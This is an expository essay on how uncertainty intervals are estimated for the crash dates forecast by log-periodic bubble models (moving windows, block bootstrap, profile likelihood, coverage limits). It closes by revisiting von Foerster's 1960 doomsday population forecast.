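Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues (2009) use the simplest form of this practice in *The Chinese Equity Bubble*, a forecast for the Shanghai Composite index published on 10 July 2009. Their prices ran from 15 October 2008 to 9 July 2009. They kept the end of the window fixed and moved the start forward in 15-day steps, which gave ten fits, each with its own critical time. All ten critical times fell between 10 July and 10 August. The dates a fifth of the way from either end of the list were 17 and 27 July, and the team called the range between them a "20%/80% quantile confidence interval".

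In *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009) gave the bubble a 60% chance of ending between 17 and 27 July, and an 80% chance between 10 July and 10 August. The index peaked on 4 August, outside the first range but inside the second. An unpublished update with five more days of prices narrowed the 80% range to between 19 July and 3 August, which missed the peak by a day.

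The ten fits shared most of their data, so their dates were not independent. If the dates had been independent draws from the right distribution, 80% would have been a good label for the wide range, because an eleventh draw falls between the earliest and latest of ten nine times out of eleven. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) also labels that range inconsistently, as running from the 10% to the 90% quantile in one place and from 5% to 95% in another.

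In their fuller analysis, Jiang and colleagues moved the start or the end of the window in steps of five days. They fitted each window three times, because the search begins at random points and can reach different solutions. They discarded any fit whose critical time fell before the end of the window or whose other parameters did not describe a bubble. For the 2007 Shanghai bubble, 72 of 124 fits with a moving start survived. The quantiles describe only the surviving fits, so they leave out every window in which the fit did not indicate a coming end. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (2019) still followed this practice, giving 10 June to 22 July as the 20%/80% range for the 2015 Chinese bubble.

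Brée and colleagues object to this practice. A stiff parameter would barely change when the fitting window moved, so the scatter in the fitted date is evidence of sloppiness. But the spread across refits need not match the standard error.

### What trimming shows for a simple average

The size of the mismatch can be worked out exactly for a simple average. Take n independent readings, each with variance σ². Their average has variance σ²/n, and the square root of that is the standard error. Now drop k of the readings and average the rest. The new average has variance σ²/(n − k). It shares its remaining data with the old one, so the variance of the difference between them is

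σ²/(n − k) − σ²/n = k/(n − k) × σ²/n

The refit variance is therefore k/(n − k) times the true sampling variance. Dropping a tenth of the readings makes this factor 1/9, so the refit spread is a third of the standard error.

| Share of readings dropped | Refit spread ÷ standard error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 2.00 |

The analyst chooses what share of the data to drop, and that choice determines how much the refits scatter. The same formula also explains the law school result. Dropping one of the 15 schools gives a factor of 1/14, whose square root is 0.27, and the spread of the refits was indeed about 0.27 times the corrected standard error.

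The ten Shanghai windows can be treated the same way. If the steps were calendar days, the last window left out about half of the record, and the others left out less. For an average of independent readings, ten such windows would typically have a spread of about 0.45 times the standard error, so multiplying the spread by 2.2 would give the standard error.

The critical time has no such multiplier, because late readings count far more than early ones in the log-periodic curve, whereas an average weights every reading equally. With the 1987 parameters above, and the oscillations again left out, moving the critical time by one day shifts the curve by about 15 points on the last day but only 1 point on the first. Dropping the oldest readings therefore removes little of the direct information about the date, while dropping the newest removes a lot. Sornette and Johansen's answer to Feigenbaum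 rests on the same fact. It is also a reason not to rely on moving only the start of the window. All ten Shanghai fits shared the final weeks, so any noise in those weeks pushed all ten dates the same way.

The multiplier would also depend on where the fit had landed, because the valley floor is flatter in some places than in others, as it was for the two decay rates. And if dropping a few days moves the best fit into another dip, the date jumps by an amount unrelated to the number of days dropped. An analyst could find the right multiplier by simulating many bubbles and refitting each one, but the simulation would give the standard error directly, without the windows.

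### Days that resemble each other

The arithmetic so far assumes that the readings are independent, but daily share prices are not. If the index is above the fitted curve today, it will very probably be above it tomorrow.

Brée and colleagues modeled the gap between the index and the curve as a first-order autoregressive process, in which each day's gap is the previous day's gap times (1 − λ), plus a new random shock. The memory loss, λ, was 0.06 for the 1987 Hang Seng fit. So 94% of today's gap carries over to tomorrow, and half of a gap fades in about 11 days.

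Under this rule the correlation between two days is 0.94 raised to the number of days between them. The variance of an average over a long record is then larger than for independent days by the factor

1 + 2 × (0.94 + 0.94² + 0.94³ + …) = 1.94/0.06 ≈ 32

Dividing 834 days by 32 gives 26, so three years of daily prices carry about as much information for estimating an average level as 26 independent readings. Lin and colleagues found memory losses between about 0.02 and 0.06 for seven bubbles in several countries. At 0.02, the 834 days would be equivalent to about nine independent readings.

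This changes how well the data can distinguish the two curves in the first table, which put the end 34 and 68 days away. Over the whole window they differ by about 17 points on average (as a root mean square). If the daily gaps were independent, the later date would raise the loss by about 54 times the noise variance, which is more than seven standard errors, and we could rule it out. With correlated gaps, the evidence shrinks by a factor of roughly 32, because the curves drift apart slowly compared with the 11-day memory. The rise is then about 1.7, or 1.3 standard errors, so both dates are acceptable. The critical time is therefore poorly determined in practice because of both the flat valley and the correlated noise.

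Correlation also affects trimming, and the effect depends on which days are deleted. Deleting a random tenth of the 834 days hardly changes an average, because the neighbours of each deleted day have nearly the same gap. The refit spread would be only about a seventeenth of the standard error. Deleting 83 consecutive days removes whole swings of the index, and the refit spread stays close to a third of the standard error, as with independent readings. Moving the window is therefore better than deleting scattered days, but at that amount of trimming it still understates the error of an average threefold.

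### A thousand artificial bubbles

To measure the uncertainty in the critical time, Brée and colleagues generated artificial bubbles with a known critical time. They took a log-periodic curve with the 1987 parameters and added correlated noise with a memory loss of 0.06 and daily shocks of about 25 points. This noise produces a typical gap of 73 points between the series and the curve, close to the 68 in the real fit. They made 1,000 such series and fitted each one repeatedly, moving the end of the data closer to the critical time with each fit.

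By about 60 trading days before the end, the average of the fitted dates had settled on the true date, so the fitting method is not badly biased at that point. But a forecaster has only one series to fit, and the standard deviation of the date fitted to a single series was about half the time remaining. With 60 trading days left, that date was typically wrong by about 30 trading days.

This test is favourable because the artificial prices followed the log-periodic curve, which eliminated model error, and because Brée and colleagues chose the 1987 crash, which the curve fits better than it fits the other crashes. They expected real forecasts to be worse.

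The preprint makes a mistake in converting the standard deviation into intervals. It assumes that the fitted dates follow a normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. With a standard deviation of half the time remaining, the 95% interval extends 0.98 of the time remaining in each direction. It runs roughly from today to twice as far away as the critical time, which matches the preprint. For an 80% interval the multiplier is 1.28, so the interval should extend 0.64 of the time remaining in each direction, but the preprint gives a third. An interval that narrow would contain the true date only about half the time.

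The published version of the paper changes these figures. It drops the 80% interval and gives a "20–80%" window of one standard deviation either side and a "5–95%" window of two. (It also restores the ω that the preprint left out of the formula.) These windows err in the other direction. The 20% and 80% points of a normal distribution lie 0.84 standard deviations from the mean, and the 5% and 95% points lie 1.64 away, so both windows are about a fifth too wide for their labels. With 60 trading days left, the figures are:

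| Interval | Preprint | Published version | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (20–80% points) | – | ±30 days | ±25 days |
| 80% (10–90% points) | ±20 days | – | ±38 days |
| 90% (5–95% points) | – | ±60 days | ±49 days |
| 95% | ±60 days | – | ±59 days |

Even the last column is approximate. Brée and colleagues justify the normal distribution by saying they checked the residuals, the daily gaps between the prices and the curve. But when the model is nonlinear, normally distributed residuals do not make the fitted dates normally distributed. The fitted date also cannot fall before the last reading, so its distribution has to be cut off on one side. Still, when the warning comes, an interval with 95% coverage includes nearly every day from tomorrow to a date twice as far away as the true one.

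Brée and colleagues thought the windows published by Sornette's group were too narrow because they were tighter than this best case. The 2009 Shanghai forecast only partly supports that criticism. Its last price was from 9 July, 26 days before the peak. The rule from the simulation gives a spread of half that time, or 13 days, so a 60% interval should have been about 22 days wide and an 80% interval about 33. The published 60% interval was only 10 days wide, but the published range of all ten dates was 31 days wide, close to the expected 80% width. In the later update, with 21 days to go, the 80% range should have been about 27 days wide and was only 15.

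A forecaster could not have made this comparison in advance, because it uses the true date of the peak. On 9 July, the middle of the ten-day window that Bastiaensen and colleagues published was 13 days away. Applying the rule to that distance gives a 60% interval of 11 days, which is close to their ten. When noise makes the fitted date too early, it also makes the calculated error too small, so a forecast can look more precise when it is less accurate.

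One peak is not enough to tell how often such intervals contain the true date. That requires applying the moving-window method to many bubbles, real or artificial, and Brée and colleagues did not apply it to their 1,000 artificial ones. They recommended Bayesian estimation as a better way to get an interval from a single series. Sornette's group answered its critics in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Bubble Model* (2011).

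## The date of a stock market crash: attempts to give it an interval

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, agreed that "sloppiness is real, but is not an issue with an appropriate methodology". They recommended a wide search for the best fit, a formula with fewer nonlinear parameters, many fitting windows instead of one, and a bootstrap that keeps neighbouring days together. The wide search and the simpler formula help find the lowest point of the loss. The windows and the bootstrap are meant to show how far the fitted date may lie from the true date, which is harder.

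### Finding the best fit

To avoid stopping in the wrong dip of the loss landscape, Sornette's group begins with a "taboo search", which tries points all over the landscape and records the regions it has visited to avoid returning to them. They then start the downhill method from the best points it finds and keep several good fits.

Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, made the search much easier with a school identity. If τ is the time remaining until the critical time, then

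cos(ω ln τ + φ) = cos φ × cos(ω ln τ) − sin φ × sin(ω ln τ)

The phase φ now appears only in two constants that multiply known curves. For any choice of critical time, exponent α and frequency ω, four linear equations give the best values of these constants and of A and B. The computer therefore searches over three numbers instead of four.

Filimonov and Sornette tested this on the Shanghai index from July 1999 to May 2011, moving a six-month window through the data. They never found more than three dips for critical times up to 90 days ahead, and most windows that looked like a bubble had only one.

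The rewritten formula removes one cause of jumping dates, but it does not shorten the valley. It describes exactly the same curves, so the lowest loss attainable for each critical time is unchanged. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (Filimonov, Demos and Sornette, 2016) describes a very long valley along which the critical time and ω increase together. When the critical time is far away, doubling both the time remaining and ω leaves the oscillations inside the window almost unchanged.

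### Reshuffling the gaps in blocks

In the bootstrap that Sornette and colleagues recommend, the analyst fits the curve once and records the gap between it and each day's price. The analyst then cuts the gaps into blocks of, say, 25 days, shuffles the blocks, and adds the gaps back to the curve to make an artificial price series. The analyst fits many such series and uses the scatter of the fitted dates as the uncertainty. Unlike the method of Brée and colleagues, which used autoregressive noise, this one does not assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution.

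Blocks of 25 days keep the correlation between neighbouring days but lose the longer correlations. In the 1987 Hang Seng fit, 94% of each gap carried over to the next day, so two gaps 25 days apart still had a correlation of about 0.21. Correlation this strong multiplies the variance of a simple average by 32, but random 25-day blocks give a factor of only about 16, so the bootstrap's standard error for the average is about 30% too small. If 98% of each gap carries over, as in the most persistent of the bubbles that Lin and colleagues studied, the bootstrap gives less than half the right standard error.

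Longer blocks would help, but a 240-day window holds fewer than ten 25-day blocks. The recorded gaps are also smaller than the real noise, because a seven-parameter curve fits some of that noise. The refitted dates centre on the original fitted date, so if noise has pushed that date into a steep part of the valley, they will cluster there.

### Two simulations compared

Sornette and colleagues also tested their fitting method on artificial bubbles. They took 240 days of data from a curve whose critical time was day 300, then made 200 series by adding independent normal noise and another 200 by adding independent noise with heavier tails. They kept the ten best fits to each series, which gave 2,000 estimates for each type of noise.

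With normal noise, the fitted crash dates averaged day 296, with a standard deviation of 20.4 days. With heavier-tailed noise, they averaged day 295, with a standard deviation of 20.8 days. In the 2010 test by Brée and colleagues, the standard deviation was about half the time remaining before the crash, or 30 days at the same distance from it.

| | Brée and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues |
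|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | 1,000 | 200 for each type of noise |
| Days of data | about 800 | 240 |
| Days until the critical time | 60 | 60 |
| Rise of the noise-free curve | about fivefold | about twelvefold |
| Noise | correlated from day to day | independent |
| Standard deviation of the fitted date | about 30 days | about 20 days |

The most important difference is the kind of noise. Independent errors above and below the curve largely cancel within a few days, but correlated errors stay on one side for weeks. This looks like a bend in the curve, and fitting the bend can shift the estimated critical time.

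Sornette and colleagues partly made up for this by using very large noise. Its standard deviation was 5% of the highest logarithm of the price, or about 0.41, so a typical price was 50% above the trend or a third below it. Real indices do not scatter like that. But when estimating a slowly changing curve, independent noise of 0.41 does about as much damage as correlated noise of 0.41/√32, or 7%. The correlated noise in the 2010 test was about 10% of the index at the start of the bubble and 2% at the end. So the noise affected the two tests more similarly than the difference in its size would suggest.

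The signal in the 2011 test, however, was unusually strong. The curve rose about twelvefold in 240 days, and its oscillations were larger than the theory allows. In the theory, the risk of a crash cannot be negative, which limits the oscillations to α/√(α² + ω²) times the size of the main term. This limit is 0.07 for the test's values of α = 0.7 and ω = 10, but the test used 0.2. The noise-free curve falls by more than 60% in its first 60 days. Large oscillations make the date easier to find because the fit can "lock-in" on them, as Sornette and Johansen put it.

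Sornette and colleagues criticized the 2010 work, arguing that a downhill search can get stuck without a wide search first, which might have widened the spread of the dates in the 2010 test. They also argued that 834 days is too long a window for the simple formula. That may be true of real prices, but the artificial series followed the formula from beginning to end.

The two results conflict much less than the conclusions drawn from them. With 60 days left, a 95% interval runs from about 20 to 100 days ahead by the 2011 figure and from tomorrow to about 120 days ahead by the 2010 figure. Sornette and colleagues saw "significant skills in forecasting" in their result, while Brée and colleagues called theirs "at the frontier of being exploitable". Neither group tested how often an interval calculated from one series by moving windows or a block bootstrap contains the true date, which is what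 a forecaster most needs to know.

### Fixing the date and refitting everything else

A profile likelihood gives an interval from a single series without any resampling. It takes four steps:

1. Fix the critical time at some date.
2. Adjust all the other parameters to get the best fit for that date, and record the loss.
3. Repeat for every date under consideration.
4. Keep the dates whose loss is not significantly higher than the lowest one.

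If the gaps are independent and normal, the usual 95% rule is to keep a date when

n × ln(loss for that date ÷ lowest loss) < 3.84

where n is the number of readings. With 120 daily prices, this keeps every date whose loss is within about 3.3% of the lowest.

In the model y = 1 + 1/θ from the first section, a profile likelihood gives a different interval from the standard error. If the measurement is 1.2 and its typical error is 0.1, the standard error formula gives a 95% interval of 5 ± 4.9, or roughly 0 to 10. The profile likelihood keeps every θ whose prediction lies within 0.196 of the measurement, which gives about 2.5 to 250. If the measurement is 1.1, it keeps every θ above 3.4, with no upper limit, and every θ below −10.4 if θ can be negative.

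A standard error cannot produce intervals like these. It treats the valley as a symmetrical bowl, so its interval is symmetrical and, unless the bowl's steepness is zero, finite. The profile uses the lowest loss at each date, so if that loss levels off below the cutoff, the interval has no end on that side.

Filimonov and colleagues applied the method to the Shanghai index in 2015, using the 180 days up to its peak on 12 June. The best fit put the critical time on 7 July. The loss had a second minimum at 18 June, where it was only about 1.2% higher and the likelihood was 0.64 times that of the best date. The June fit had an ω of 5.85, just below the lower limit of 6 that the group usually imposes, but the interval for ω ran from 5.47 to 6.07. The data therefore did not clearly violate the limit, though an analyst applying it strictly could have discarded the June date.

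### The modified version

When a model has many other parameters, profile likelihood overstates how precisely the data determine the crash date. For each candidate date, it treats the best values of the other parameters as if they were known exactly. The same problem arises in estimating the noise variance. Dividing the loss by n gives too low a variance because the curve was fitted to the same data. The standard remedy is to divide by n minus the number of fitted parameters.

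The modified profile likelihood, which Ole Barndorff-Nielsen proposed in 1983, extends this remedy to other parameters. It multiplies the profile likelihood at each date by a correction factor. Roughly, the factor is larger for dates at which many combinations of the other parameters fit almost as well as the best one. Multiplying by it is close to averaging over the other parameters instead of choosing their best values. The factor also makes the answer independent of how the analyst writes the other parameters, for example with φ or with the two constants that replace it. The exact factor is too hard to calculate for the log-periodic curve, so Filimonov and colleagues used an approximation.

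In the Shanghai example, the correction moved 18 June ahead of 7 July as the most likely date. The likelihood of 7 July was 0.91 times that of 18 June, and Filimonov and colleagues treated the two dates as competing scenarios.

They then tested the method on one artificial bubble with independent noise of 3%. At 192 and 161 days before the end, they could not identify the end date, partly because they searched only 150 days ahead. At 131 and 100 days, the dates fitted from windows longer than about 300 to 400 days began to converge on the right one. At 70 and 39 days, the dates from windows of 100 to 300 days did too.

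The results on real bubbles were less consistent. For the American market in 1987, fits made as early as 15 April gave an October date for almost all window lengths. For Shanghai in 2015, windows of 100 to 200 days and of 400 to 500 days gave the June peak, the longer ones as early as April, but fewer fits met the group's limits than in the American case. For the NASDAQ technology bubble of 2000, windows of 100 to 350 days gave an April date when the data ended on 9 February. On the other analysis dates, the fits either broke the group's limits or gave a different end date. Overall, windows of different lengths tended to give different dates. Filimonov and colleagues attributed this disagreement, which the artificial bubble had not produced, to model error.

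They kept every date whose likelihood was at least 0.05 times the highest. In a simple one-parameter problem this would give about 98.6% coverage, but they did not claim that coverage here. They argued that coverage is hard to interpret for a unique event like a bubble, because one would have to imagine the same history unfolding in many universes. But anyone who publishes intervals for many bubbles, or simulates many bubbles, can count how many intervals contain the end date. One artificial bubble and three famous real ones are too few to measure coverage.

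The method also assumes that the daily gaps are independent, as they were in the simulation. If correlation reduces the information in the data by a factor of 32, a date with a calculated relative likelihood of 0.05 should have one of about 0.91. Intervals for real prices are therefore likely to be too narrow, with or without the correction factor.

### Why a finite interval cannot always be right

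A better formula cannot solve the problem completely. In 1987 the statisticians Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved that in certain models, no method can always give a finite interval and also keep its stated coverage. The econometrician Jean-Marie Dufour extended the result in 1997. It applies when the link between a parameter and the data can be arbitrarily weak, so that enormously different values can produce almost identical data.

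The model y = 1 + 1/θ is such a case, since θ = 10,000 and θ = 1,000,000 both predict a measurement of almost exactly 1. Suppose a method always gave finite intervals that contained the true θ 95% of the time, whatever θ is. If the measurements centre on exactly 1, the intervals vary from one measurement to the next, but each has a finite upper end, so some number M lies above 99% of them.

Now suppose the true θ is above M and large enough that 1/θ is negligible next to the measurement error. The measurements are practically the same as before, so about 99% of the intervals still end below M and miss the true value. The coverage is about 1%, which contradicts the claim.

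The loss of coverage begins long before this extreme. The next table compares the usual formula with the profile likelihood when the measurement error is 0.1, the target is 95%, and θ can have either sign:

| True θ | Coverage of the usual interval | Coverage of the profile interval | Share of profile intervals with no finite limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 48% |
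| 20 | 68% | 95% | 92% |
| 100 | 34% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 95% | 95% |

The profile method keeps its coverage by admitting, often, that the data set no upper limit.

The critical time has the same property. With α = 0.5 and 240 days of data, a curve without oscillations departs from a straight line by only about 0.4% of its rise if the critical time is ten years away, and by 0.08% if it is fifty years away. The noise in any real price series would hide this difference.

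Quantiles of refitted dates are always finite, whether the refits come from moving windows or a bootstrap, so no choice of windows or blocks can give them the right coverage for every possible critical time. An analyst can avoid the theorem by setting a latest possible date in advance, since the whole permitted range is then a finite interval that always contains the true date. But the answer may then depend more on the limit than on the data. Filimonov and colleagues had this problem with their 150-day limit. For Shanghai windows longer than 550 days, the most likely date lay beyond the limit, and they described the resulting intervals as completely misleading.

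### How the forecasts have done

In *Birth or Burst of Financial Bubbles* (2017), Guilherme Demos and Didier Sornette found that the log-periodic model dates the start of a bubble much more precisely than its end. One reason is that the start has data on both sides of it, while a forecaster estimating the end has only the data from before it.

Sornette's group had announced individual forecasts in advance since the 1990s. In November 2009 they began publishing them in a systematic series, partly to answer the charge that they reported only their successes. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) set out to test whether researchers can recognize bubbles before they end and bracket the end date "with a reliability better than chance". A year later, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) gave the digital fingerprint of a document that named 27 current bubbles, with windows of likely end dates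 for 25 of them. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, which lets readers who later get the file check that it hasn't changed.

This design prevents the group from picking out successful forecasts afterwards, but beating chance is a weaker goal than correct coverage. Twenty-five windows are also a small sample. With 80% coverage, about 20 would contain the end date, and anything from 16 to 24 would be unsurprising, but a method with only 65% coverage would also get about 16. Bubbles that end in the same market fall would effectively make the sample even smaller, because their forecasts would succeed or fail together.

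Scoring the forecasts also requires a definition of a crash, since a bubble can end without one. Lin and colleagues had claimed few false alarms because all five bubbles they identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 preceded well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues counted any fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks as a crash and found twelve in that period. Only two of the five bubbles preceded one of these crashes.

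False alarms matter more when more assets are searched. According to *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014), the group's Financial Crisis Observatory was monitoring tens of thousands of assets every day by 2014. Lin and colleagues had found a false-positive rate of about 0.2% on simulated prices. Even at that rate, 10,000 assets without bubbles would give about 20 false alarms.

Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, tested a common way of confirming a bubble, in which analysts fit the curve within standard limits and then check whether the gaps between the curve and the prices return to zero instead of wandering. He shuffled real S&P 500 returns at random, which destroys any log-periodic pattern, and built 1,000 artificial price histories from them. The test confirmed a bubble in 84.8% of the monthly histories and 82.8% of the daily ones, although its nominal error rate was 1%.

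The fit itself causes most of this. A flexible curve follows the data closely, so the gaps between them seem to return to zero even when the price wanders at random. Grobys forced every fit to stay within the limits, whereas Lin and colleagues counted a fit outside them as a rejection, which explains part of the difference from their 0.2%. When Grobys recalculated the cutoff from the shuffled histories, the result for the S&P 500 from 1980 to 1986, the run-up to the 1987 crash, was no longer significant.

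For the monthly S&P 500 from 1871 to 2022, he also fixed the critical time at each of 200 values and refitted the other parameters. Many of these dates gave a loss within 0.5% of the lowest. Starting the search from 500 random points produced 263 successful fits, with critical times from 2025 to 2174, the latest he allowed. Half of these critical times were later than about 2118, and the typical loss was only 0.1% above the best.

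Whether a 0.5% difference is enough to exclude a date depends on the noise. If the 1,823 monthly gaps were independent, the profile rule would give 9.1, above the cutoff of 3.84, and would exclude the date. But when someone fits one smooth curve to 150 years of prices, the gaps last for years, so the same difference is weak evidence.

For the daily data from 1980 to 1986, Grobys compared his forecast with two earlier ones. He placed the critical time 109 trading days after the data ended, while the earlier forecasts placed it at 158 and 294 days. The crash came at 202 days. By the rule from the 2010 simulation, the standard error at that distance is about 101 days, so all three forecasts were within one standard error of the crash date. An interval that reflected this error would have covered most of 1987 and some of 1988.

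*Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (December 2025) found log-periodic oscillations in two past bubbles in Tehran. The signal was weaker in the bubble of 2019 to 2020, where correlated noise remained a plausible explanation. The fits were made with hindsight, so they do not test a forecast interval.

Petrillo (2024), in *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models*, tried the simplified search on 565 simulations of a chaotic system with sudden collapses. He stopped the data when the system had reached a quarter, a third or half of its peak. The average error in the date did not differ significantly between these stopping points. He took this as an answer to Feigenbaum's complaint that the fits are not specific to the time before a crash. He gave significance levels but not the sizes of the errors, so a forecaster cannot use the result to decide how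 wide an interval should be.

### Deciding when not to forecast

An unbounded interval is one way to decline to give a date. Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) proposed another in *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* They worked with simulated failures of communication networks and wanted a check that an operator could run before trusting a predicted date.

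When they built a log-periodic pattern into the data, the fit found the critical time to within about six steps from 400 steps away. But a close fit was no evidence that the pattern existed. The curve explained more than 99% of the variation in plain accelerating trends that had no oscillations. Their check therefore accepts a date only if the data meet four conditions:

- The window contains at least three full oscillations.
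- A test for regular cycles in the gaps has a false-alarm probability of at most one in a thousand.
- The oscillations explain at least 10% of the variation that a smooth curve leaves over.
- The full curve fits much better than the smooth one by a standard statistical test (an F-statistic of at least 10).

Counting oscillations alone accepted 85% of smooth power-law curves and 60% of pure-noise series, because the fits contained spurious rapid oscillations. All four conditions together accepted every genuine case and rejected all 40 series in each of five groups without a log-periodic pattern. With only 40 series per group, the true false-positive rate in a group could still be as high as about 7%.

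They also simulated 12 collapses that arose from overloaded equipment, with no log-periodic pattern built in. The log-periodic method gave no reliable warning of any of them, while a classifier trained on earlier collapses detected all 12. The check correctly indicated that the log-periodic method should not be used in these cases.

Share prices are a harder test. None of the five groups wandered at random as prices do, and random wandering is what fooled the bubble test that Grobys examined. The count of oscillations also depends on the critical time, because it equals

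(ω ÷ 2π) × ln(time from the window's start to the critical time ÷ time from its end to the critical time)

For the Shanghai window of 2015, a critical time of 7 July gives 2.4 oscillations and 18 June gives 3.2. Only the June date would pass that condition, although the two dates fit the data almost equally well.

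## The year the world population was to become infinite

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which forecast that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The paper got this date by fitting a curve to estimates of past population. The date resembles the critical time of a market bubble, except that the curve's height becomes infinite as well as its slope. The date has passed. The world had about 8.3 billion people in October, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

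Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, did not expect the forecast to come true. Time (1960) reported that he used the equation to draw attention to the danger of accelerating growth and to argue for birth control. The paper's subtitle made the date conditional on the population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". But the equation was fitted to data, with stated errors, so the forecast can be checked against the following 66 years.

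### Why the curve becomes infinite

If a population grows by the same percentage every year, it doubles at regular intervals. It gets very large but is never infinite. Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, so that the population levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population might then be better at feeding and protecting itself, and its growth rate would rise with its size N:

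growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants. Suppose k is 1. Then a population of 4 billion grows at twice the percentage rate of a population of 2 billion, and the number of people added per year is a × N². The result is easiest to see in the reciprocal, 1/N, which changes at the rate

−(1/N²) × (a × N²) = −a

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A straight line that keeps falling must reach zero, and N is infinite when 1/N is zero. If t₀ is the year when that happens, then N = 1/(a(t₀ − t)). The same steps with N^(−1/k) in place of 1/N give the general formula:

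N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

K is another constant, equal to the population one year before t₀.

When k is 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 1,000 years left, the first doubling takes 500 years, the next 250, the next 125, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 1,000 years, so the population becomes infinite at the end of them.

### The fit and what happened next

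Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. Least squares gave these values:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = 179 billion ± 14 billion
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The population estimates typically differed from the fitted curve by 7%. The day in November comes from the .87 in the fitted year, but that precision is meaningless when the year has an error of 5.5 years.

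The next table compares the curve with current United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Curve | United Nations | Curve's growth over the decade | Actual growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 17% | 23% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 21% | 20% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 27% | 20% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 37% | 16% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 59% | 14% |
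| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 143% | 12% |

The population grew faster than the curve in the 1960s, about as fast in the 1970s and more slowly ever since. But it had built up enough of a lead to stay above the curve until the mid-1990s. Writers therefore disagree about when the forecast failed. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, say the divergence became evident in the late 1970s, around when the population began growing more slowly than the curve. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* puts it around 2000, soon after the population itself fell below the curve.

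The growth rate fell below the model's prediction before the population total did. In 1987 the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The population was indeed about 7% above the curve, but the curve required growth of 2.5% a year by then, and actual growth was well under 2%. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, but concluded that data from 1960 to 2010 no longer supported the model.

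### A later date with a different exponent

In the formula, a later date can partly make up for a larger exponent k. *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive version of the curve and suggests t₀ = 2100 with k = 1.17 as another reasonably good fit. The table below compares the published curve with two others. The first uses these values and is rescaled to match the published curve in 1958. The second has t₀ = 2040, with the k and K that bring it closest to the published curve over the nine dates up to 1958. Populations are in millions.

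| Year | 2026.87, k = 0.99 | 2040, k = 1.04 | 2100, k = 1.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 92 | 116 |
| 1000 | 187 | 186 | 247 |
| 1500 | 362 | 367 | 502 |
| 1650 | 504 | 516 | 703 |
| 1750 | 684 | 702 | 944 |
| 1800 | 833 | 855 | 1,130 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,498 | 1,816 |
| 1950 | 2,432 | 2,374 | 2,543 |
| 1958 | 2,712 | 2,616 | 2,712 |
| 2000 | 6,885 | 5,524 | 4,087 |
| 2020 | 26,560 | 11,370 | 5,306 |

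The 2040 curve stays within 4% of the published one up to 1958, which is less than the 7% scatter of the estimates. The 2100 curve is about 40% higher than the published one in 1500 and 1650, and 36% higher in 1800. Changing its scale and raising k to about 1.24 would still leave a typical difference of 10%. If the 24 estimates scattered by 7% around the published curve, the loss for the adjusted 2100 curve would be about three times the loss for the published one.

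The date is therefore sloppy over a decade or two but not over seventy years. Relative to the time remaining, it is much better determined than the crash dates in the previous sections. The curves still give widely different forecasts. The two that match in 1958 give 6.9 and 4.1 billion for 2000, and the actual population was between the two.

The trade-off also casts doubt on the published error in k, which is only 0.009. Moving the date 5.5 years later requires raising k by about 0.02 to keep the fit as good as possible. As a rough check, suppose the 24 estimates were spread evenly over the nine dates in the table up to 1958, each with an independent error of 7%. The Hessian then gives a standard error of about 7 years for the date and 0.03 for k. If the date is fixed in advance, the error in k falls to 0.013.

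The published error in k is closer to the figure calculated with the date held fixed. This fits a guess by David Roodman, who studied the long-run growth of the world economy for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he wondered how anyone could have done the full fit in the age of the slide rule, and thought it most likely that von Foerster and colleagues first chose a date somewhat informally. With the date fixed, taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, and ordinary least squares gives the other two parameters.

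### What the 5.50 years measured

The standard error in the date, unlike the one in k, is about the right size for what it measures. It allows for fresh scatter in the 24 estimates but assumes that the curve holds until the last day. It leaves out the chance that families would start having fewer children, as they did. Two standard errors either side of the date gives a range from 2016 to 2038, but by 2016 the population was growing by little more than 1% a year. More estimates of the past would have narrowed that range without improving the forecast, because the problem was model error.

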